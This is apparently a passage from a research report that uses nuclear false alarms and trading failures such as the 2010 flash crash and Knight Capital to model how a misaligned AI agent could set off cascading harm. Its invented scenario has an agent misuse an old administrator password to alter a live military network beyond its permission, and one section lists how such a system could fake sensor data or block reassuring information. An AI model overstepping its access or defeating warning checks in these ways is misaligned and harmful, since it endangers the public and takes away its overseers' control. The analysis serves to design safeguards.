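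Communications and command networks are one example. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the United States, China and Russia each use some assets for both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. An attack meant to weaken an enemy's conventional forces could therefore look like an attack on its nuclear ones. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* reports that the Pentagon acknowledged this problem in 2019, writing in a report on Chinese military power that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could create "use-or-lose pressures", meaning that a country may fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it uses them.

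Posen's theory is about wars that have already begun, so it does not cover how likely a peacetime intrusion is to start one. But the intrusion would create a similar ambiguity, because the victim might not know whether the intruder was targeting the conventional or the nuclear part of the network.

Work on "catalytic war", in which a third party sets two others fighting, deals more directly with misattribution. The political theorist Arthur Lee Burns analysed it in 1959. As Schelling describes that analysis, a mischievous third party can provoke war if it can commit a visible act whose author is unclear. Johnson gives a modern example in which a third party launches a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command network, and the state mistakes it for a rival's preparation to strike first.

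A misaligned agent could provoke a war between two rival states without wanting one, if one state blamed the other for the agent's intrusion. But an agent that did not want a war would not try to frame anyone. The intrusion would have to resemble the rival's work by chance, or happen when officials were ready to blame the rival for almost anything.

### Many harms at once

The theories so far mostly cover one disturbance at a time. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers several together. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of its parts, and that the result will be a catastrophe. By catastrophe, Bales means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but the interactions could matter in less severe cases too.

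Bales focuses on how one harm can weaken society's ability to deal with the next. Cyberattacks may use up the money and staff that governments need for other emergencies, much as Covid at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. False information makes it harder to agree on what is happening. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, and wealthy people who can protect themselves from the effects have less reason to act. An institution might therefore handle an AI incident badly after several other harms, even if it could have managed that incident alone.

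Bales doesn't estimate how strong the interactions in the model are or how fast they work, and deliberately leaves out interactions that reduce harm, such as an accident that leads to better regulation. Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to study.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a catastrophe with no single cause and compares it to the start of the First World War. In its scenario, terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the United States government panics and withdraws new models from general use, but development continues in secret. Rumours about the secret models spread, partly because one or two of them have acted in the outside world without permission as a result of misalignment. China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

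The misaligned systems in this scenario do little direct damage, but they matter because they make each side more afraid of what the other may have. Everyone's behavior is understandable given their incentives and the time available, so it would be hard to prevent such an outcome by removing one bad actor. But if almost anything could set off the disaster, it is hard to tell from the scenario which safeguard to build first. The whole sequence may also still be unlikely, even if each step is believable.

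### A simple model of the damage

A small model shows why delay matters so much. Harm continues to grow while people detect the problem, decide what to do and stop it. If harm starts at H₀ and doubles every d minutes, then by the end it is

H = H₀ × 2^((t_detect + t_decide + t_stop) / d)

Here t_detect is the detection delay, and t_stop lasts until the harm stops growing, which may be well after the agent is shut down. Suppose harm doubles every ten minutes, and people take 30 minutes to detect the problem, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to stop it. In that hour the harm doubles six times, growing to 2⁶ = 64 times its original size. If detection took only 10 minutes, there would be two fewer doublings, and the harm would grow to 16 times its original size. If harm doubled every five minutes instead, it would grow to 4,096 times its original size in the full hour.

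Harm that grows by doubling eventually reaches a limit. An intruder that starts on one machine in a network of 50 runs out of machines before the sixth doubling is complete. Dividing the network into separate parts lowers this limit, which is one reason looser coupling helps even if nobody detects the problem any faster. Many harms grow steadily instead, and stopping them in a third less time prevents only about a third of the damage.

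The formula covers harm from the original process but not harm from a mistaken response. Suppose the harm starts at $10,000 and doubles every ten minutes, and detecting and stopping it take 40 minutes in total. The harm reaches $160,000 if responders decide immediately and $640,000 if they first spend 20 minutes checking, so checking adds $480,000. If a mistaken response would cost $10 million, checking is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that mistake by more than 4.8 percentage points.

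For an automatic pause that is easy to reverse, this calculation favours speed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automated limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the cause. For a retaliatory strike, where a mistake could kill thousands or millions of people, the calculation usually favours waiting. The exception is Schelling's problem, in which leaders believe they could lose the ability to respond at all if they wait.

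### An invented scenario

In this invented scenario, countries A and B both have nuclear weapons and are in a military standoff. A contractor in country A uses an AI agent to reduce delays on a network that carries ordinary military messages and some data from early-warning radars. The agent has permission to change settings only in a test area, and it could not resist a shutdown.

| What happens | What must be true | What would break the chain |
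|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an old administrator password and uses it to change the live network, because this will finish its task sooner. | The agent oversteps its permission, and the password still works. | The contractor cancels old passwords, or a person must approve every live change. |
| The new settings overload the network. Traffic moves automatically to a backup, which fails too. | The backup uses the same settings, so one cause disables both. | The backup has independent settings, or a circuit breaker restores the last ones that worked. |
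| Radar data arrives with gaps. Officers find an unauthorised login and suspect that B is preparing an attack. | The officers do not know about the agent, and B is a believable culprit. | The contractor's records reach the officers quickly, or satellites on another network show no attack. |
| A's leaders put their missile forces on high alert. | They fear that B could destroy those forces if they wait. | Enough of A's forces could survive a first strike. |
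| B knows nothing about the login. It sees A preparing for war and raises its own alert, which A takes as confirmation. | Each side sees the other's precautions as hostile. | A tells B about the fault, and B has a way to check. |
| A bombs a command centre that serves both B's conventional and nuclear forces. B's leaders consider using nuclear weapons before they lose them. | A's leaders act before the investigation ends, and the centre has both roles. | A's leaders wait, or their war plans exclude shared command centres. |

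All four routes appear here. Automated processes spread the fault, the gaps in the data give officers false information, the officers blame B, and A's response causes most of the damage. The agent needed only a forgotten password and the willingness to use it, and did not need to know that there was a crisis.

The chain is also long, with six steps. If each step had a 30% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the chance of completing all six would be about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. With 100 separate incidents, the chance that at least one would complete all six would be about 7%. If each step instead had a 70% chance, a single incident would have about a 12% chance of completing all six. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on conditions that nobody has measured.

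The crisis raises several of these chances at once. On an ordinary day, the officers would be more likely to suspect a technical fault, and A's leaders would have less reason to fear waiting. The same intrusion might then cause only a few hours of poor communications.

During the first two steps, shutting down the agent and restoring the settings would probably end the harm. After A blames B, officials also need evidence of what happened, and after B raises its alert, that evidence has to convince both governments. A's officers might learn the truth within an hour and still struggle to persuade B that the alert was a mistake.

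## Nuclear false alarms and near misses

In false alarms of nuclear attack, the officers on duty had only minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because senators, auditors and the Defense Secretary all wrote accounts of them.

### How the American system sorted alarms

The United States relied on infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars, which later tracked the missile itself. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, analysed the data in Colorado. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and some radars also sent data directly to all these command posts, so officers could compare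 it with NORAD's results.

Ambiguous warning data led to a conference call at one of three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, who could take first steps to protect their forces. A missile attack conference would include the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted these calls for the Senate over the 18 months to June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, to judge possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

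Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two with false data inside the warning system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980, probably by mistake, since the Defense Secretary's memo written that week mentions only a display conference. The counts also leave out most computer faults, because NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980. Its staff guessed that two or three a year produced false information.

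### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario, but staff could not immediately tell, and they began alerting other commands. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of what followed. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Commanders judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then NORAD had sent up fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

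Later accounts differ on important details. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes rather than six for NORAD's assessment. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces raised their alert level, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had access to the records but also a reason to reassure the president.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, test software "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Many accounts instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape. The collection also retells the best-known story about these alarms, in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning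 to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. The hour fits June better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

The November alarm also caused a diplomatic quarrel. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the letter "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought no reply was needed. The administration sent a message calling Brezhnev's claims "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained about that message too. If the two governments could not discuss a harmless alarm calmly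 in peacetime, they would have found it harder to clear up a more serious one in a crisis.

The next alarms came from a faulty circuit. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown's memo to President Carter, traces the trouble to 28 May 1980, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre's showed 9,000. Nobody took any alert action. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Its display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

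Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The incident still lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way of ending the incident and making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered precautions, and Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and an adversary might have noticed the movement.

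NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty 46-cent circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its staff saw nothing wrong and could not see what they were sending. The error returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. A software change made after the first alarm had failed to catch the error. Random 2s do not fully explain the episode, because one display had shown 9,000 missiles and another showed 6.

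NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings. It also switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting crews. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD had also set up a separate $16 million test site so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system.

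### A satellite warning and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles, and its computer automatically alerted the general staff. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the early-warning bunker, reported in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He was largely guessing, but he knew that the system had flaws and reportedly thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile engines.

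The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates how much depended on him. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning after him. Soviet forces also planned mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed. On a warning alone, the leadership would probably have issued at most a preliminary order that made missile forces ready to receive a launch command. But Petrov could not be sure of this, and if he had mistakenly confirmed the warning, his superiors would have had less reason to doubt the computer.

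In January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs why it looked like a submarine-launched American Trident missile. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The burnt-out third stage then rose into view behind the fourth, at about the distance that a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile. The rocket also dropped its nosecone at a similar height and speed. It was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack.

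Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields and almost certainly showed no launches, but they could not rule out an attack from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific. Missiles from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them, and missiles from the Pacific could have destroyed it without warning. Russian leaders, including President Boris Yeltsin, reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues warned in 2000 that a repeat would be more dangerous, because most of the satellites had since failed or reached the end of their lives. The remaining ones could watch the American fields for at most 17 hours a day.

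### The dispute over Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack.

The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) presents the case that the war scare was real, based largely on a 1990 review by a presidential advisory board. The review concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes the American intelligence officer Leonard Perroots on some of the evidence: Soviet-bloc air forces had stopped routine flying for a week, and on 9 November photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany.

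American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, although the agencies had seen evidence of heightened readiness. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using Warsaw Pact archives, that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood what it was.

Both sides of the debate accept that some Soviet units became more ready to fight, but they disagree about whether this shows fear among Soviet leaders or ordinary caution during a rival's exercise. Aircraft on air defence alert fit either explanation. If the fear was real, American leaders caused it without knowing, and their own agencies still doubted it months later.

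### A drill in Hawaii and a missile in Pakistan

The 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii shows how slowly an institution can correct a mistake that has reached the public. On 13 January, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill. According to the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 report, the supervisor played a recording that included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". An officer who believed the attack was real sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The software asked the officer to confirm but did not require a second person to approve the alert. The American military quickly confirmed that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one. The false warning frightened the public but had no direct connection to nuclear forces.

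On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistani territory and killed nobody. Pakistan said its air force had tracked it from launch. India publicly admitted the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, then dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was real. Pakistan did not retaliate, but there was only one missile, little damage and no military crisis under way. It might have reacted differently to several missiles, or to one missile during a crisis.

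### What a misaligned system could imitate or remove

The table lists what probably limited each incident and what a misaligned system would have needed to do to defeat it.

| Incident | What limited it | What would have defeated this |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | False data from several separate sensors |
| NORAD, June 1980 | The same check, and numbers that made no sense | False sensor data and a consistent attack on every display |
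| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Petrov's doubt, with more levels of command above him | A larger false attack, preferably with false radar data too |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Satellites saw no launches from American missile fields, and leaders had time to watch the rocket | Loss of the satellite data, or false signs of further launches |
| Hawaii, 2018 | The military's own sensors showed no missile | False military data, or a block on the correction |
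| India and Pakistan, 2022 | One missile, little damage and no crisis | More missiles, or a launch during a crisis |

An AI system that controlled one message processor could send false warnings as the faulty circuit did, but more convincingly. It could send every command post the same numbers in a believable order, which would remove two of the three reasons officers gave for doubting the warnings in 1980. The third reason, that the sensors had detected no attack, would be much harder to remove. Satellites and radars detect different physical effects, and their data reached the command posts by separate routes, so the system would need access to several of them at once.

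Combining data from all the sensors in one AI system would create a risk of common-cause failure, because a fault in that system could distort all the data at once. Direct sensor feeds, like those that exposed the errors in 1979 and 1980, are therefore worth keeping even if the combined picture is usually better.

An AI system would need less skill to block reassuring information than to fake an attack. In 1995, satellites helped reassure Russian leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields. If a system had cut the satellites' link to Moscow, the leaders would have known about a suspicious rocket but had no way to check those fields. A system could also leave leaders less time to decide, for example by delaying the message that explained an alarm. It could not change how long a missile takes to arrive or how many weapons would survive a first strike.

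Political context is also hard to fake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low political tension with making officers sceptical of the 1979 alarm. A partly capable system could worsen a crisis with false messages, but it could not easily invent one that diplomats, journalists and allies would all confirm. If it caused a false alarm during a real crisis, deliberately or by accident, it would not need to fake the context.

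A person's doubt is the least reliable of these protections. Petrov doubted the warning because he knew the system had flaws and the attack on his screen was oddly small. An officer whose system had worked well for years and now showed a large, orderly attack would have neither reason for doubt. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects automation bias to grow because people see algorithms as faster and more scientific than themselves. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, since there is little evidence on nuclear escalation.

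Most of these possibilities require a system that deliberately deceives. An agent that oversteps its limits to finish a task would be more likely to cause a fault like the one in 1980, with scattered errors that sensors contradict. It could also repeat the 1979 mistake by connecting test data to a live system, particularly if that helped it complete a test. The historical safeguards should work better against such accidents than against deliberate imitation, but even the harmless accidents of 1980 twice led bomber crews to start their engines.

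### What near misses prove

People disagree about whether these alarms show that the system is safe or fragile. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irreversible step. Brown had similarly written in 1979 that the system corrects errors before they "cascade in a dangerous way". Warrior Maven, a defence news site, published an argument that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, noting that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

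GAO reported in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms might have turned out worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting they had designed parts of the system badly.

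Much of this disagreement is about how many safeguards remained. In June 1980, a launch would have required several more decisions by senior leaders, so war was not close in that sense. But some of the safeguards that held would have failed under different conditions, and we can't tell how many from a single alarm on a quiet night.

A record of harmless false alarms is only weak evidence that the system is robust. Suppose a serious false alarm has a 10% chance of causing a launch in a fragile system and a 0.1% chance in a robust one. The chance of getting through five such alarms without a launch is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in the fragile system and 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, in the robust one, which is only about 1.7 times as high. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence, because a full nuclear war started by one of these alarms could have left nobody to study the record.

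The record is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had never released official details of the 1995 incident and that some Russians denied that any false alarms had occurred. Secrecy may hide worse cases, but writers also tend to retell the most dramatic known incidents, sometimes with details that the documents do not support.

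In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk from one route to an unplanned nuclear war, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in about 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and one of the three did. He then put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war at 10% to 50%. The yearly risk is

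0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5%

That is a chance of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year, or between 1% and 22% over 50 years. The whole range comes from the last two factors, which are judgments. The estimate also leaves out false alarms outside such a crisis, so it does not measure the danger added by the incidents of 1979, 1980 or 1995.

### AI in warning and command

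Computers have long helped to identify missile launches. The designers of the Soviet satellites were proud that a computer rather than a person made the assessment that reached Petrov. During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. If the system lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could start the launch of the remaining missiles. Johnson mentions media reports that Perimeter's Russian successor now uses AI, but there is little public evidence for this.

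Newer AI systems combine and interpret much more data. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, cites Maven, an American military system that merges sensor data, detects and tracks objects, and supports decisions. Maven is a general military tool, but like a missile-warning computer, it has to turn data from many sensors into one picture. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of United States Strategic Command, said that AI could help people make decisions in nuclear command but must never make those decisions for them.

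Governments have made similar promises about launching nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made comparable commitments. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

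A promise that covers only the decision would allow an AI system to produce the warning a leader relies on. The American promise also covers actions that inform the decision, but it leaves open how much of the analysis a person must be able to check. In every American and Soviet false alarm described here, humans controlled any launch, and the danger came from the warnings their equipment produced. Experiments with language models in war games raise the separate question of what advice an AI might give once leaders believe a warning.

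RSIS argues that AI may detect activity faster than leaders can interpret it, so leaders may take precautions too early. It suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, can be reversed, creates commitments or narrows leaders' later options. By these tests, starting bomber engines in June 1980 was a fairly safe precaution, because the crews could shut them down and the aircraft never left their bases. The takeoff of a Pacific Command aircraft was riskier, because others could have seen it and NORAD had already found that there was no attack.

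## Flash crashes and trading errors

In the nuclear false alarms, officers had a few minutes to decide whether to believe a warning. Trading programs can react to one another thousands of times in that time, so a market disturbance may spread before anyone can judge it. The evidence about these disturbances is also unusually detailed, because exchanges record the time, price and account behind every trade.

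### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. Between 2:41 p.m. and 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the main indexes fell another 5 or 6%. According to the authorities, the crash erased $1 trillion in market value within minutes (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). Most prices had recovered by about 3:08 p.m.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated together. Their staff report traced the trigger to a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect its investments against further falls. At 2:32 the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to sell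 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule works well when heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very quickly and rarely holds anything for long. They bought contracts and resold them to each other. In 14 seconds just before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program counted all this as volume, so it sold more.

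A small calculation shows how strong this loop could be. Let V be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, and let m be the number of trades that each contract from the program sets off, including the first sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (V + mS) in the next. Its sales level off at

S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

With V at 20,000, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute if m is 1, about 3,300 if m is 5, and 18,000 if m is 10. If m is above 11, sales keep growing until the order is complete. The values of V and m are invented. The real program averaged about 2,600 contracts a minute while prices fell, so the loop probably doesn't explain the crash by itself.

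The market also had too few traders willing to hold what the program sold. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. The 16 high-frequency accounts they identified never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Slower market makers, who also earn money by buying from sellers and reselling to buyers, never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. Other traders bought most of the difference and probably sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

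No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders changed their trading pattern as prices fell. Even on the three ordinary days, these traders made 55% of the sales to waiting buyers just before the price dropped a step, compared with 34% at other times. On 6 May, shortly before the low point, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. The slower market makers did change their pattern, and some stopped trading. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

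At that moment the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told regulators that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. At one point, Apple traded for almost $100,000 a share. Once ordinary orders had gone, all that remained were placeholder orders at extreme prices, which nobody had expected to be filled. In 20 minutes, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had started. The exchanges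 later cancelled those trades.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) denied that one large seller was to blame. It pointed out that Waddell & Reed accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of its selling took place while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' figures support the point about rising prices, since the program had sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when trading paused.

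The 5% figure is less convincing than it looks. Much of the total volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, but somebody had to keep the contracts Waddell & Reed sold. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so 35,000 was a very large number for that market to absorb in 13 minutes.

In 2015 American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. They accused him of "spoofing", placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. According to Hedgeweek, a court order found that his fake sell orders on the day of the crash were worth from $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

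Sarao's manipulation of the price that day may not have caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full set of orders at millisecond intervals in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title. They found almost no relationship between orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, and later price movements. They therefore thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation. But they could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how those programs worked.

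Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the fall. As the crash began, public reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 started to arrive late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, late reports were marked as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell which were out of date. If so, the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the delays may have been only a symptom of very heavy trading.

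Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* emphasises the links between markets. Traders normally keep an asset's price similar across markets by buying it where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If they stop, each seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. As evidence, INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the first shares this happened to were the first to crash.

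These explanations can all be partly true. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been so unstable that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. In their simulation, the risk of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up existing orders to slower investors.

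The dispute matters for misaligned AI because people responding to an incident would need to know who or what started it. The crash took less than five minutes, but regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation and almost five years to charge Sarao, and researchers still disagreed after that. If a trading agent had been partly responsible, its developer might not have known in time to stop it from doing the same thing again.

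### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the code, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

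The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without testing Power Peg again. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market even after the original orders were complete.

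In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, and the monitoring screen lagged and did not show the account's limit.

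The limit was $2 million, and nothing connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so they would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic block would have stopped the orders long before anyone could read an email, even if no one knew about Power Peg.

Staff then made the fault worse. The trouble had begun on the new code's first day, so they understandably guessed that the new code was the cause. While the system was still trading, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, which then started running there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide staff through such an incident and no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute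 of trading, so disconnecting 20 minutes earlier might have saved about $200 million.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and on Monday morning sent out prices based on it. The mistake, of the same kind as NORAD's in 1979, cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses of August 2012 pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight merged with another trading firm the following year.

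### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022 but made a typing error that created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day.

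The trader saw pop-up warnings about the size of the order but was able to override them. Better Regulation, a regulatory news service, attributes this to poor design. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, 24 times the intended amount. Stockholm's main share index briefly fell by about 8%. It was a public holiday in Britain, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes, so fewer people than usual were probably watching.

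The automatic block stopped 57% of the order, and the warnings stopped none of it. The program had sold less than 1% of the rest when the trader cancelled. If it had tried to sell everything immediately, noticing the mistake within minutes would have been much less useful. Limiting how fast a program can act is therefore valuable even when nobody has foreseen the error, because it gives people time to notice.

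Two British regulators fined Citigroup more than £61 million in total, including the £33.88 million penalty in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). An AI agent with the same permissions as the trader could dismiss the same warnings. An agent determined to finish its task would have more reason to dismiss them than a person who had not read them, so a warning is weak protection unless someone else has to approve the order.

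### False news

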